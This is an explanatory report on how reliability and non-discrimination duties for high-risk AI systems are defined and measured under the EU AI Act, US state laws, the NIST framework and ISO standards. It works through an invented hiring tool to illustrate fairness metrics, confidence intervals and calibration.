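# Reliability and non-discrimination requirements for high-risk AI systems: how they are defined, measured and enforced

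## What is a high-risk AI system, and what do reliability and non-discrimination mean for one?

A high-risk artificial intelligence (AI) system is one that a law subjects to strict duties because of what people use it for. Typical uses are choosing whom to hire, deciding who gets a loan, and diagnosing or treating patients. Laws and guidance commonly call for these systems to work reliably and not discriminate. Neither demand includes a test for whether a system meets it, and much of the work of regulators, standards bodies and auditors is to develop one.

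### High-risk by use

The term "high-risk AI system" comes from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can be a safety component of a regulated product; the European Commission's overview page *AI Act* gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. Or it can have a use listed in the Act's *Annex III*, which covers eight areas. The listed uses include filtering job applications, scoring a person's creditworthiness (but not detecting financial fraud), triaging emergency patients, and helping police assess the risk that someone will offend or re-offend.

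Tools used in the same field can fall on either side of the high-risk line. The European Commission's guidance page on recruitment and work, *Employment*, treats a tool that ranks CVs as high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores are a primary input to their decision. A tool that only schedules interviews belongs to the same area of use but is exempt from the strict duties because it performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that helps a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy is outside the category because the candidate runs it and the employer doesn't control it. The same language model could be used in all three products. The classification depends on a tool's use rather than its quality, so a carefully built CV ranker is as high-risk as a shoddy one. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, give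 providers, deployers and authorities fuller advice on where the line falls.

American states have similar laws under other names. Colorado's first AI law used the term "high-risk", but its replacement governs "automated decision making technology" that materially influences "consequential decisions" about consumers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). California's rules concern "significant decisions". *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for the privacy association IAPP, compares the two states' rules. Both cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care, and Colorado adds insurance and essential government services.

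The laws differ more on how much of the decision the system has to make. In Colorado, the output only has to guide or assist a decision and be more than a trivial factor in it. California's rules apply only where the system substantially replaces human judgment, so a system is out of scope if a reviewer understands its output, weighs it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. A CV ranker whose output is reviewed by an attentive recruiter would be high-risk in the EU, very likely covered by Colorado's law, and probably outside California's.

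### Provider and deployer

The duties fall mainly on providers and deployers, which the EU AI Act defines in *Article 3*. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A software firm that sells a CV ranker is a provider, and an employer that buys and uses it is a deployer. A company that builds a ranker for its own recruiters is both.

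The split between provider and deployer matters for testing because only the provider has the model and the test results, while only the deployer has the actual applicants and decides what happens to those near the bottom of the ranking.

The provider also decides what the system is for. Article 3 defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", and the intended purpose includes the uses that the provider describes in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A claim in a sales brochure can therefore become part of the standard for judging the system's performance.

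### Four kinds of rule

People in this field speak loosely of "requirements", and the word covers rules of very different force.

A voluntary framework is organised advice that itself imposes no penalty on companies that ignore it. The most influential one is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, including "valid and reliable" and "fair – with harmful bias managed".

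A technical standard is a document in which a standards body sets out definitions, methods or requirements in enough detail for engineers to work from. Following one is usually voluntary, but a law can give a legal advantage to those who do. In the EU, a provider that follows a harmonised standard (one written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal) gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot have this effect; it has to contain requirements that a system can meet or fail.

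Binding law, such as the AI Act or Colorado's statute, applies whether or not a company has agreed to it, and the state can enforce it.

An employer can use its purchase agreement to require a vendor to follow the NIST framework, which is otherwise voluntary. The vendor then owes that obligation to the employer and generally not to job applicants, because a contract binds only the parties who signed it. Colorado's new statute also limits what these contracts can do. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it voids clauses that purport to indemnify a party, such as a vendor or employer, for its own discriminatory acts involving automated decision-making technology.

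A vendor that advertises its tool as "aligned with NIST" is claiming to follow good advice, but that does not establish whether the tool is lawful.

### An invented hiring tool

An example with invented figures makes the two requirements easier to understand. Suppose a provider tests a fictional hiring tool on 1,000 applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. The tool either advances each applicant to an interview or rejects them. Suppose also that the provider knows which applicants are actually qualified, although real employers seldom find out how the people they rejected would have done.

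| Outcome | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified and advanced (true positives) | 240 | 96 | 336 |
| Qualified but rejected (false negatives) | 60 | 24 | 84 |
| Unqualified but advanced (false positives) | 60 | 56 | 116 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives) | 240 | 224 | 464 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means only that the tool advanced the person, and "true" means that advancing them was correct. Nearly every measure of reliability or fairness for such a tool comes from dividing some of these counts by others.

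| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | qualified people advanced ÷ all qualified people | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | unqualified people advanced ÷ all unqualified people | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | qualified people advanced ÷ all people advanced | 80% | 63% | 74% |
| Base rate | all qualified people ÷ all applicants | 50% | 30% | 42% |
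| Selection rate | all people advanced ÷ all applicants | 50% | 38% | 45% |

The true positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator. The true positive rate matters to qualified applicants because it is the chance that the tool will recognise one of them as qualified. A recruiter reading the shortlist cares about precision, which is the chance that a person on it is qualified.

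Precision is lower in group B, even though the tool's error rates are the same in both groups, because group B has a lower base rate of qualified applicants. Of its 400 applicants, 280 are unqualified, and a 20% false positive rate lets 56 of them through alongside 96 qualified people. In group A, the same rate lets 60 unqualified people through alongside 240 qualified ones.

### Disparity, bias and discrimination

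The tool advances 50% of group A and 38% of group B. This gap of 12 percentage points is a disparity, a measured difference between groups in outcomes or errors. The groups also differ in precision, but not in the true positive rate. Measuring a disparity does not establish what caused it or whether it is lawful.

Bias, a systematic skew, is one possible cause. NIST distinguishes skews in institutions and society, in data and computation, and in how people think, and stresses that each can arise without prejudice or discriminatory intent. The invented tool's error rates show no sign of bias. But suppose the provider had judged who was "qualified" from supervisors' past ratings, and those supervisors had underrated people in group B. The 30% base rate would then partly reflect their bias. Every figure calculated from it would carry the same skew, and readers could not detect it from the tables.

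Discrimination is a legal conclusion. It covers treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, and also indirect discrimination (disparate impact in US law), in which a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group and its user cannot justify it. Whether the 12-point gap is discriminatory therefore depends largely on who is in group B. The employer may well have to justify the gap if group B consists of women. If it consists of people who applied in the last week before the deadline, there is no obvious legal problem unless applying late correlates with a protected characteristic.

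EU legislators likewise distinguish bias from discrimination, treating unlawful discrimination as one possible result of bias. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, describes the provider's task as detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law".

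A system can also exclude people even if its predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups. NIST gives the example of a system that is inaccessible to people with disabilities. An applicant who cannot complete the online form is missing from the data used to compare groups.

### Four choices before any test

California's rules combine the two requirements. A business that uses a covered system for significant decisions must normally let people either opt out or appeal to a human. According to Zweifel-Keegan, that duty does not apply to a tool used in a hiring decision only to assess ability to perform, provided it "works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating". Someone must make four choices before it is possible to determine whether the invented tool "works" in this sense.

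Judging whether the tool works requires choosing a metric first. The tool finds 80% of the qualified people in each group, but 74% of the people it shortlists are qualified, and the figure falls to 63% for group B. Whether the tool discriminates also depends on the metric, because its error rates are the same across groups but its selection rates differ.

Precision also depends on the applicant pool. The 74% figure applies to a pool in which 42% of applicants are qualified. If an employer's whole pool resembled group B, the same tool would have a precision of 63%. This is why NIST calls for accuracy figures to come with realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. Someone also has to decide which groups to compare, since a comparison of men with women can miss a gap that affects only older women.

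"Threshold" has two meanings, and someone has to set both. One is the cut-off score above which the tool advances an applicant. A higher cut-off generally advances fewer unqualified people but also rejects more qualified ones. The other is the pass mark the tool must meet. The tool would satisfy a rule that at least 70% of the people advanced must be qualified, but would narrowly fail if the rule required 75%. A limit on the gap in selection rates would also need a number.

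The last choice is the time period over which the system must be reliable. NIST takes its definition of reliability from an international standard, in which the item must perform as required "for a given time interval, under given conditions". A single test covers only the conditions at the time it is run. If the employer later rewrites the job description, or applicants start using chatbots to write their CVs, the earlier results come from conditions that no longer apply.

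NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. In 2024, the Joint Research Centre doubted that the European standards could prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It thought the standards should instead require providers to demonstrate that the ones they selected are appropriate. It is hard to see an alternative, since an error rate that is tolerable in shortlisting job applicants may not be tolerable in emergency triage. But this approach lets providers make the initial choice of the criteria their own systems must meet.

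### The law in December 2026

Most of the rules written specifically for high-risk systems have yet to take effect. In the EU, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the postponement. The Colorado and California rules both start on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by the company xAI could delay Colorado's. Colorado's implementing rules were still an interim draft in late October. Writing then for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) asked for a grace period of at least twelve months after the final version, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. NIST is revising its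 framework. Ordinary anti-discrimination law already applies to employers and lenders, whether or not they use AI.

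## What does the NIST framework ask an organisation to do?

The AI Risk Management Framework asks an organisation to work out what could go wrong with an AI system, measure what it can, record what it found and what it left unmeasured, and act on the results. The organisation decides how good the results must be. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, as Congress had directed in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as independent of sector and use, so a hospital, a bank and a firm that sells CV rankers all use the same text. The framework's first part describes the properties of a trustworthy system, and its second, the Core, lists outcomes for an organisation to achieve. An online companion, the Playbook, suggests ways to achieve them.

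### Seven characteristics, with one as the base

NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and "fair – with harmful bias managed". Its diagram puts "valid and reliable" underneath the others because NIST considers this a necessary condition of trustworthiness. If the invented hiring tool's scores had nothing to do with who can do the job, equal selection rates would only mean that it rejected good applicants from both groups at random, and an explanation of someone's score would have nothing to do with their ability.

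NIST calls an accurate but opaque system undesirable, and holds that a system is only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristic.

NIST takes its definitions of the four base terms from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The definition of validation comes from ISO 9000, and the other three come from ISO/IEC TS 5723, which ISO publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

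| Term | Definition | For the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use | Evidence that the people it advances can do this job |
| Reliability | Ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions | It works as well on next spring's applicants as on last autumn's |
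| Accuracy | Closeness of results to the true values, or to values accepted as true | It sorts 800 of the 1,000 test applicants correctly |
| Robustness | Ability to keep up performance in a variety of circumstances | It still works when applicants write their CVs with a chatbot |

Under these definitions, an organisation can't validate a tool until someone has written down the requirements for its intended use, and "rank candidates well" is too vague to be one. The definition of accuracy also allows a tool to be measured against values that people merely accept as true, such as supervisors' skewed ratings of who is qualified.

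NIST also warns that accuracy and robustness can conflict. A model fitted closely to one employer's past applicants may do better on similar people and worse on everyone else. NIST's definition of robustness includes limiting harm to people when the system is used in a setting nobody planned for. For example, a ranker that receives a CV in a language it can't process should pass it to a recruiter rather than give it a low score.

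### Fair, with harmful bias managed

The seventh characteristic has a clumsy name because NIST doesn't think anyone can build an unbiased system, so it doesn't ask for one. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), NIST's main publication on the subject, states that zero risk of bias is not achievable. It adds that some bias is deliberate and useful, as when a shopping site favours products a customer is likely to want. The realistic aim is to find the harmful biases and limit them. Even that wouldn't guarantee fairness, since people's ideas of what is fair vary between cultures and uses.

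NIST sorts bias into three kinds, and the hiring tool could suffer from all of them at once.

Systemic bias comes from institutions and society. Suppose the employer has for decades recruited from a few universities that hardly anyone in group B attended. Most of the successful employees in its records will then be graduates of those universities, and a model trained on the records will learn to favour such graduates.

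Computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples. If the provider trained the model on 10,000 old applications and only 300 came from group B, the training data contained few examples of how qualified people in that group describe their experience, and the model may make systematic errors when assessing them. Schwartz and colleagues contrast this with random error, which distorts single results but balances out on average.

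Human-cognitive bias concerns how people read a system's output and fill in what is missing. For example, a recruiter who sees a low score next to a CV with a two-year gap might assume that the gap explains the score and stop reading, even if the gap had no effect on the score.

These need different remedies. More data from group B would help with the thin sample but would not change the behaviour of the recruiter who stops reading. If the new data came from the same past hiring decisions, it could even strengthen the preference for certain universities. Schwartz and colleagues complained in 2022 that work on AI bias concentrated on datasets and algorithms and overlooked human and institutional sources. Those are also harder for a provider to test. It can run the model on 1,000 applications in its own office, but it can't easily observe the recruiter, who works for the customer.

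### From Govern to Manage

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups the desired outcomes under four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and numbers each outcome. Suppose an employer is thinking of buying the hiring tool.

Govern covers the organisation as a whole. The employer should understand which laws apply to its AI (Govern 1.1), keep an inventory of the systems it uses (1.6) and have a procedure for retiring them safely (1.7). The inventory matters because a recruitment team can subscribe to a CV ranker without the legal department knowing. The employer also documents who is responsible for what (2.1), and its executives take responsibility for decisions about risk (2.3). Because this tool comes from a vendor, the employer should plan for what happens if it fails (6.2).

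In the Map function, the team establishes the context by writing down the tool's purpose, users and setting (Map 1.1), how much risk the organisation will tolerate (1.5), the tool's knowledge limits and how people will oversee it (2.2), and the costs of its errors, including non-monetary costs (3.2). In the invented test, the tool advanced 116 unqualified people and rejected 84 qualified ones. The employer notices the first kind of error because it pays for the wasted interviews. The second kind mostly harms the rejected applicants, so an employer that counted only its own expenses would largely miss it.

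By the end of the Map function, the team should know enough to make an initial decision about whether to go ahead with the AI system. An employer with fifteen applicants a year might well decide that it doesn't need one because a recruiter can read the CVs.

In Measure, the organisation tests for the risks it identified in Map, so a risk it missed there is unlikely to be tested. In Manage, it responds to the risks, and the options NIST mentions include recalibrating the system, reducing its impact and removing it from use. The provider might retrain the model, while the employer might have a recruiter read every rejected CV that scored just below the cut-off. If the employer later starts using the tool for a different kind of job, the team goes back to Map.

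NIST expects this cycle to continue for as long as the system is in use. It says that the outcomes are not a checklist and that some organisations will select only certain items. It also says that once governance is in place, organisations can carry out the other functions in whatever order suits them.

### What the Measure items ask a team to record

Most of the framework's content on reliability and discrimination is in the Measure function. Two of the thirteen items in its second category address these subjects directly, Measure 2.5 on validity and reliability and Measure 2.11 on fairness and bias. Several other items supply the evidence for those two.

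| Item | What NIST asks for | What the hiring tool's provider might record |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1 | Choose metrics for the most significant risks first, and document what you will not or cannot measure | "We have no results for disabled applicants. Few disclosed a disability, and people who gave up on the form left no record." |
| Measure 2.1 | Document the test sets, metrics and tools | 1,000 applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, with the source and date of the data |
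| Measure 2.3 | Show performance in conditions similar to those of deployment | "All test applications were for office jobs in one country." |
| Measure 2.4 | Monitor the system in production | Monthly selection rates for each group, and the name of the person who reviews them |
| Measure 2.5 | Demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, and document how far the results generalise | True positive rate of 80%; evidence that "qualified" reflects performance in the job; no tests on senior posts |
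| Measure 2.11 | Evaluate fairness and bias, and document the results | Selection rates of 50% and 38%; true positive rates of 80% in both groups |

The Playbook's advice on Measure 2.5 is mostly about whether measurements are valid. NIST's *Measure*, the relevant Playbook chapter, warns about proxies, the measurable stand-ins that developers use for things they can't observe directly, such as "hireability". The provider should establish construct validity, meaning that its indicator measures the concept it is meant to measure. If the indicator is a supervisor's rating after one year, for example, the provider should check whether the rating tracks how well people do the job or how well they get on with the supervisor. Internal validity requires that no other factor explains the relationship the provider found. It would be lacking if high scorers did well only because the employer gave them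 better training. External validity means that the result carries over to other employers and applicants.

The Playbook also recommends measuring statistical uncertainty. The 80% true positive rate for group B is based on only 120 qualified people, so it is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. The Playbook further suggests that the provider define the tool's operating limits, log attempts to use it outside them, and decide in advance what should follow an alert, such as human review.

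For Measure 2.11, the Playbook suggests that the team first identify the type of harm, which in hiring is mainly the loss of an opportunity, and the groups at risk, including overlapping ones such as older women. The team then quantifies the harm, using a general fairness metric where one is suitable, along with metrics it has developed with the people affected. The Playbook's examples of general metrics include demographic parity, under which groups have equal selection rates, and equalized odds, under which they have equal true positive and false positive rates. The invented tool fails demographic parity but satisfies equalized odds. Finally, the team defines how large a difference it will accept, given the law and its own policies, and what it will do if the difference exceeds that limit.

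Under Measure 2.5, the organisation has to demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, and under Measure 2.6, that it is safe. Measure 2.11 only requires the organisation to evaluate fairness and bias and record the results. Read literally, Measure 2.11 is satisfied whether the provider records a gap of 12 percentage points or 40. The Playbook's advice on acceptable differences partly makes up for this, but it is optional even for organisations that adopt the framework.

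The Playbook asks teams to justify each decision not to measure a risk, and to record the metrics they considered but didn't use. If a provider published only the hiring tool's true positive rates, 80% in each group, the tool would appear to treat the groups equally. If the provider's file also records that it considered selection rates and dropped them, a customer or an auditor would know to ask about them.

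For risks that are hard to measure, NIST suggests other ways to find problems, such as letting people challenge faulty outputs, doing research with users, and rewarding outsiders who find faults (bug bounties). For example, if there is a way to complain, an applicant who couldn't complete the online form might report the problem.

### No pass mark

The framework sets no thresholds or overall pass mark, and NIST does not certify organisations that follow it. It also has no rule for settling trade-offs between the characteristics. NIST notes, for example, that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which in turn affects decisions about fairness. The provider of the hiring tool might add random noise to its records of applicants' ethnic origin so that no one can identify individuals. With so few qualified people in group B, the noise would also make any gap between the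 groups harder to measure. The provider can work out how much precision it would lose at each level of privacy, but NIST says the choice between precision and privacy depends on values, and that the organisation should make it openly and be able to justify it.

There is a good case for leaving all this open. No single number could suit every use the framework covers. NIST would have had trouble choosing one even for hiring and lending, since Schwartz and colleagues report that American regulators and courts have no uniform way of measuring unlawful bias across employment, housing and consumer finance. A fixed number would also give developers a target, and the Playbook warns that people can game metrics. A small firm can start with a few items, whereas a long list of compulsory tests might deter it from using the framework at all.

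The objection is that an organisation can claim to comply with the framework whatever it does, or nearly so. It picks the items, the metrics, the tolerances and, to a large extent, the assessors, because Measure 1.3 accepts internal experts as long as they weren't the system's front-line developers. Two providers selling identical copies of the invented tool could both follow the framework and reach opposite decisions. If both measured a 12-percentage-point gap in selection rates, a provider that had decided to tolerate up to 15 points would document the result and carry on selling, while one that tolerated only 5 would withdraw the product.

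The objection seems right about claims of compliance but less so about the work behind them. A buyer learns almost nothing from the phrase "aligned with NIST" in a brochure. But a provider that has worked through Measure 2.5 and 2.11 using the Playbook will have test sets, error rates by group and written reasons for its choices, which a provider that has done nothing will struggle to produce on request. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023), written for the privacy group EPIC, takes a similarly practical approach to the Measure function, picking out its actionable instructions. An employer can demand the provider's records as a condition of purchase, but a rejected applicant has no such leverage, and the framework gives her no right to see anything.

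The framework's looseness matters more in states whose legislatures give companies legal credit for following it, as some have done. NIST's publication on bias, however, says that it establishes no legal standard, requirement or defence.

### The ISO alternatives

Organisations that want firmer requirements than the NIST framework's often turn to ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their impact on people and society. It must also decide which of the standard's listed controls it needs, justify leaving out the others, audit itself, and correct any problems it finds. An outside body can then inspect the system and issue a certificate.

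An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system, not the product. A provider could hold one while selling a tool with a 12-point gap in selection rates, if it had assessed the gap and dealt with it by its own procedures. The standard therefore adds the external check that the NIST framework lacks, but no pass mark for error rates or disparities.

ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, is more like the NIST framework. It gives guidance on applying ISO 31000, ISO's general risk-management standard, to AI, and contains no requirements for a certifier to check.

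### The revision

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework as work still to be done. The official page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, still offers version 1.0 with a notice that it is being revised, and no public draft had appeared by early December 2026. The Playbook will change only after the framework does. Some websites describe a version 1.1 or 2.0, but a vendor that claims to follow either one is citing a document with no official standing unless NIST has published it.

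The revision's effect on non-discrimination is hard to predict. Obvious candidates for removal include the passages in Govern 3 that give priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" and in Map 1.2 that call for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. Measure 2.11, which covers testing for fairness and bias, uses none of those words, so a narrow edit would leave it as it is. A broader edit could cut parts of the framework's explanation of fairness, which begins with equality and equity. Neither edit would change an employer's duties under anti-discrimination law.

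On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI". Dickey's analysis for the IAPP, *AI by any other name?*, notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* but still lists the framework under its old name.

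### New work on testing and monitoring

While the revision is pending, NIST has been publishing more detailed material on how to test. The most relevant to a hiring tool is a draft called the TEVV-Athlon Framework (NIST AI 200-2), where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. According to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments around their own objectives. An assessment is a series of "events", each producing data on something the organisation wants to measure. For the hiring tool, one event might use last month's real applications and another the same applications after a chatbot has rewritten them. The draft covers simple statistical models as well as large language models, and comments closed on 6 October. As in the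 2023 framework, the organisation still chooses its tests, but the draft gives it more help in building them.

ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes another draft, which provides templates for documenting datasets and models in a consistent, comparable form. NIST plans to give the final text to a standards body as the starting point for a voluntary standard. Under the framework, two providers can document the same item so differently that a buyer can't compare their results. Comparable records would ease this problem.

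Other projects mainly target general-purpose models. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has drafted practices intended to make the results of automated evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible (NIST AI 800-2), and has issued a companion document on statistical models for evaluations (NIST AI 800-3). The center also says it aims to produce guidelines for developers of the most advanced models. In July, NIST announced an AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the evaluation will provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas.

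NIST covers monitoring after deployment in a separate document, NIST AI 800-4. For Measure 2.4, the Playbook recommends comparing the system's performance in use with its test results, looking for shifts in the incoming data, and checking outputs against actual outcomes as they become known. An employer using a hiring tool can do the first two almost immediately by tracking who applies and whom the tool advances. The third is harder because it may take a year to learn whether the people hired were any good, and the employer normally never learns this about the people it rejected. It therefore can't recalculate the true positive rate from its own records.

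Responsibility for monitoring is also unsettled. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop, with more than 400 participants, on managing incidents that involve AI, including malfunctions and unintended actions as well as cyberattacks. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the November bulletin announcing the resulting report, lists monitoring, evidence collection and clearer responsibilities for model developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. With the hiring tool, the employer would be the first to see selection rates diverge, but only the provider could examine the model to find out why.

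## How is the reliability of an AI system measured?

Measuring an AI system's reliability requires turning its purpose into a claim that a test could prove false. "Sorts at least 75% of applicants for office jobs correctly" is specific enough if "correctly" is also defined. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence.

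### From a purpose to a testable claim

Suppose the provider of the hypothetical hiring tool intends it for shortlisting applicants for office jobs in one country. A good test result for that use would not show how reliable the tool is for nursing applicants, so the provider would need another test before selling it to hospitals for hiring nurses.

The provider also has to define failure. The simplest definition counts every wrong decision, whether the tool advances an unqualified person or rejects a qualified one. By this definition the tool failed 200 times in 1,000, so its accuracy is 80%, both overall and in each group (480 of 600 people in group A and 320 of 400 in group B). But suppose 50 of the 200 errors were rejections of qualified people whose scanned CVs the tool couldn't read. A provider that dropped those 50 as invalid inputs would report an accuracy of 84%, although all 50 would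 still have lost their chance of an interview.

Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a generative system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. That seems right as long as the provider also reports how often this happens, because a tool that referred every CV to a recruiter would never fail but would be useless.

The test set should consist of people like those the tool will assess, and it must not include data used to train the tool. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that a test score is normally used to infer how a tool will perform on unseen cases sampled at random. Applications that one employer received last spring are not a random sample of those another employer will receive next year. NIST's Playbook therefore suggests analysing how the intended population differs from the actual one, and setting thresholds for how representative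 a dataset must be.

Evaluators should also check a test's answer key for errors. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. The models' measured accuracy was significantly higher on those 26 than on all 50.

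Accuracy is easy to understand, but it is a poor metric to use alone. A tool that rejected everybody would be correct for 58% of the 1,000 applicants and 70% of those in group B. The problem is worse for rare conditions. If 7% of hospital patients develop a disease, a system that never raises an alarm is 93% accurate. The provider should therefore report the true positive rate and precision alongside accuracy.

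Finally, the provider should set the pass mark before seeing the results. Otherwise it can set the mark just below the tool's score, or keep testing new versions until one passes. If it tested twenty versions that were all really 80% accurate, each on a fresh sample of 1,000 people, the highest score would typically be about 82%. Suppose this provider commits in advance to an accuracy of at least 75%, both overall and in every group it reports on.

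### How certain is a test result?

Another 1,000 applicants would have given a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the provider repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the tool's true accuracy. For an accuracy p measured on n people, the usual approximation is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

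With p = 0.8 and n = 1,000, the square root comes to 0.0126 and the margin to about 2.5 percentage points.

| People tested | Measured accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 80% | 77.5% to 82.5% |
| Group B (400) | 80% | 76% to 84% |
| A subgroup of 40, such as older women in group B | 80% | 68% to 92% |

The measured accuracy is the same in all three rows, but the evidence is not equally good. The whole interval lies above the 75% pass mark for all applicants and for group B, so the provider can defend its claim for both. It can't do so for the subgroup of 40, whose true accuracy could plausibly be 70%. The provider hasn't shown that the tool fails these people either. It simply tested too few of them. If the tool really is 80% accurate for them, the provider would need to test about 250 to get the lower end of the interval up to 75%. (How to test for a difference between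 groups is a separate question, and the next section deals with it.)

The formula accounts only for random sampling error. Testing a system on a million applications from a country where it won't be used would produce a very narrow interval, but the result would be irrelevant to its performance where it will be used.

### Calibration

Many systems output a probability rather than a yes or no. The probabilities are calibrated if they match what happens, so that about 70% of the applicants with a score of 70% turn out to be qualified. A common measure sorts people into bands by their scores and averages the gaps:

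Expected calibration error = sum over all bands of (people in the band ÷ all people) × |share actually qualified − average predicted probability|

Suppose the hiring tool gives only two scores. Everyone it rejects gets a 10% probability of being qualified, and everyone it advances gets 85%.

| Band | People | Predicted | Actually qualified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 548 | 10% | 84 (15.3%) | 5.3 points |
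| Advanced | 452 | 85% | 336 (74.3%) | 10.7 points |

The calibration error is 0.548 × 5.3 + 0.452 × 10.7, or about 7.7 percentage points. The scores are too extreme in both directions. A recruiter who interviewed twenty people from the shortlist would expect seventeen to be qualified but find about fifteen.

A well-calibrated system can still be useless. A tool that gave every applicant a score of 42%, the base rate, would have a calibration error of zero but couldn't distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones. Statisticians call this ability discrimination, which is unrelated to the legal term. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen qualified person scores higher than a randomly chosen unqualified one. It is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect ranking. The two-score tool has an AUROC of 0.80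 if ties count as half.

The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for qualified, 0 for unqualified), so lower is better. The slightly overconfident two-score tool gets 0.16 and the tool that always answers 42% gets 0.24, which fits the common-sense view that the two-score tool is more useful.

Researchers can apply the same measures to a language model by asking it how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues did this after each task and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, a set of research-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A firm that has people check only low-confidence answers needs good discrimination, because otherwise many errors would be among the answers nobody checks.

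### Rare failures

The formula for the confidence interval does not work when a system never fails in testing. The observed success rate p is then 1 and the margin of error is zero, which would imply certainty after a single successful test.

A better approach is to estimate how high the failure rate could plausibly be when a system has passed every trial. If a system fails once in 1,000 trials on average, the chance of n trials without a failure is 0.999 to the power of n, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 trials. After 3,000 failure-free trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at this confidence level, so 300 trials show only that the rate is below 1%. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the 1-in-1,000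 claim.

This arithmetic makes very low failure rates impractical to establish by testing alone. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this target would take about three billion hours without such an error, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers in fields with such strict targets therefore also analyse how each part could fail and what effects that failure would have.

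The trials also have to be independent and similar to real use. Running 30 CVs through the hiring tool 100 times each gives 3,000 runs but evidence about only 30 CVs. Field records have a similar problem because failures often come in clusters. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 on which self-driving test cars from four companies in California left autonomous mode. When they treated these events as independent, Waymo's rate per mile seemed to be falling slightly. Once they allowed for clustering, they could no longer distinguish the trend from no change. They could calculate a rate only because the records included the miles driven. Many collections of AI incidents record failures but not how often people used the system, so they can't show whether it is getting safer.

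### Average success and consistency

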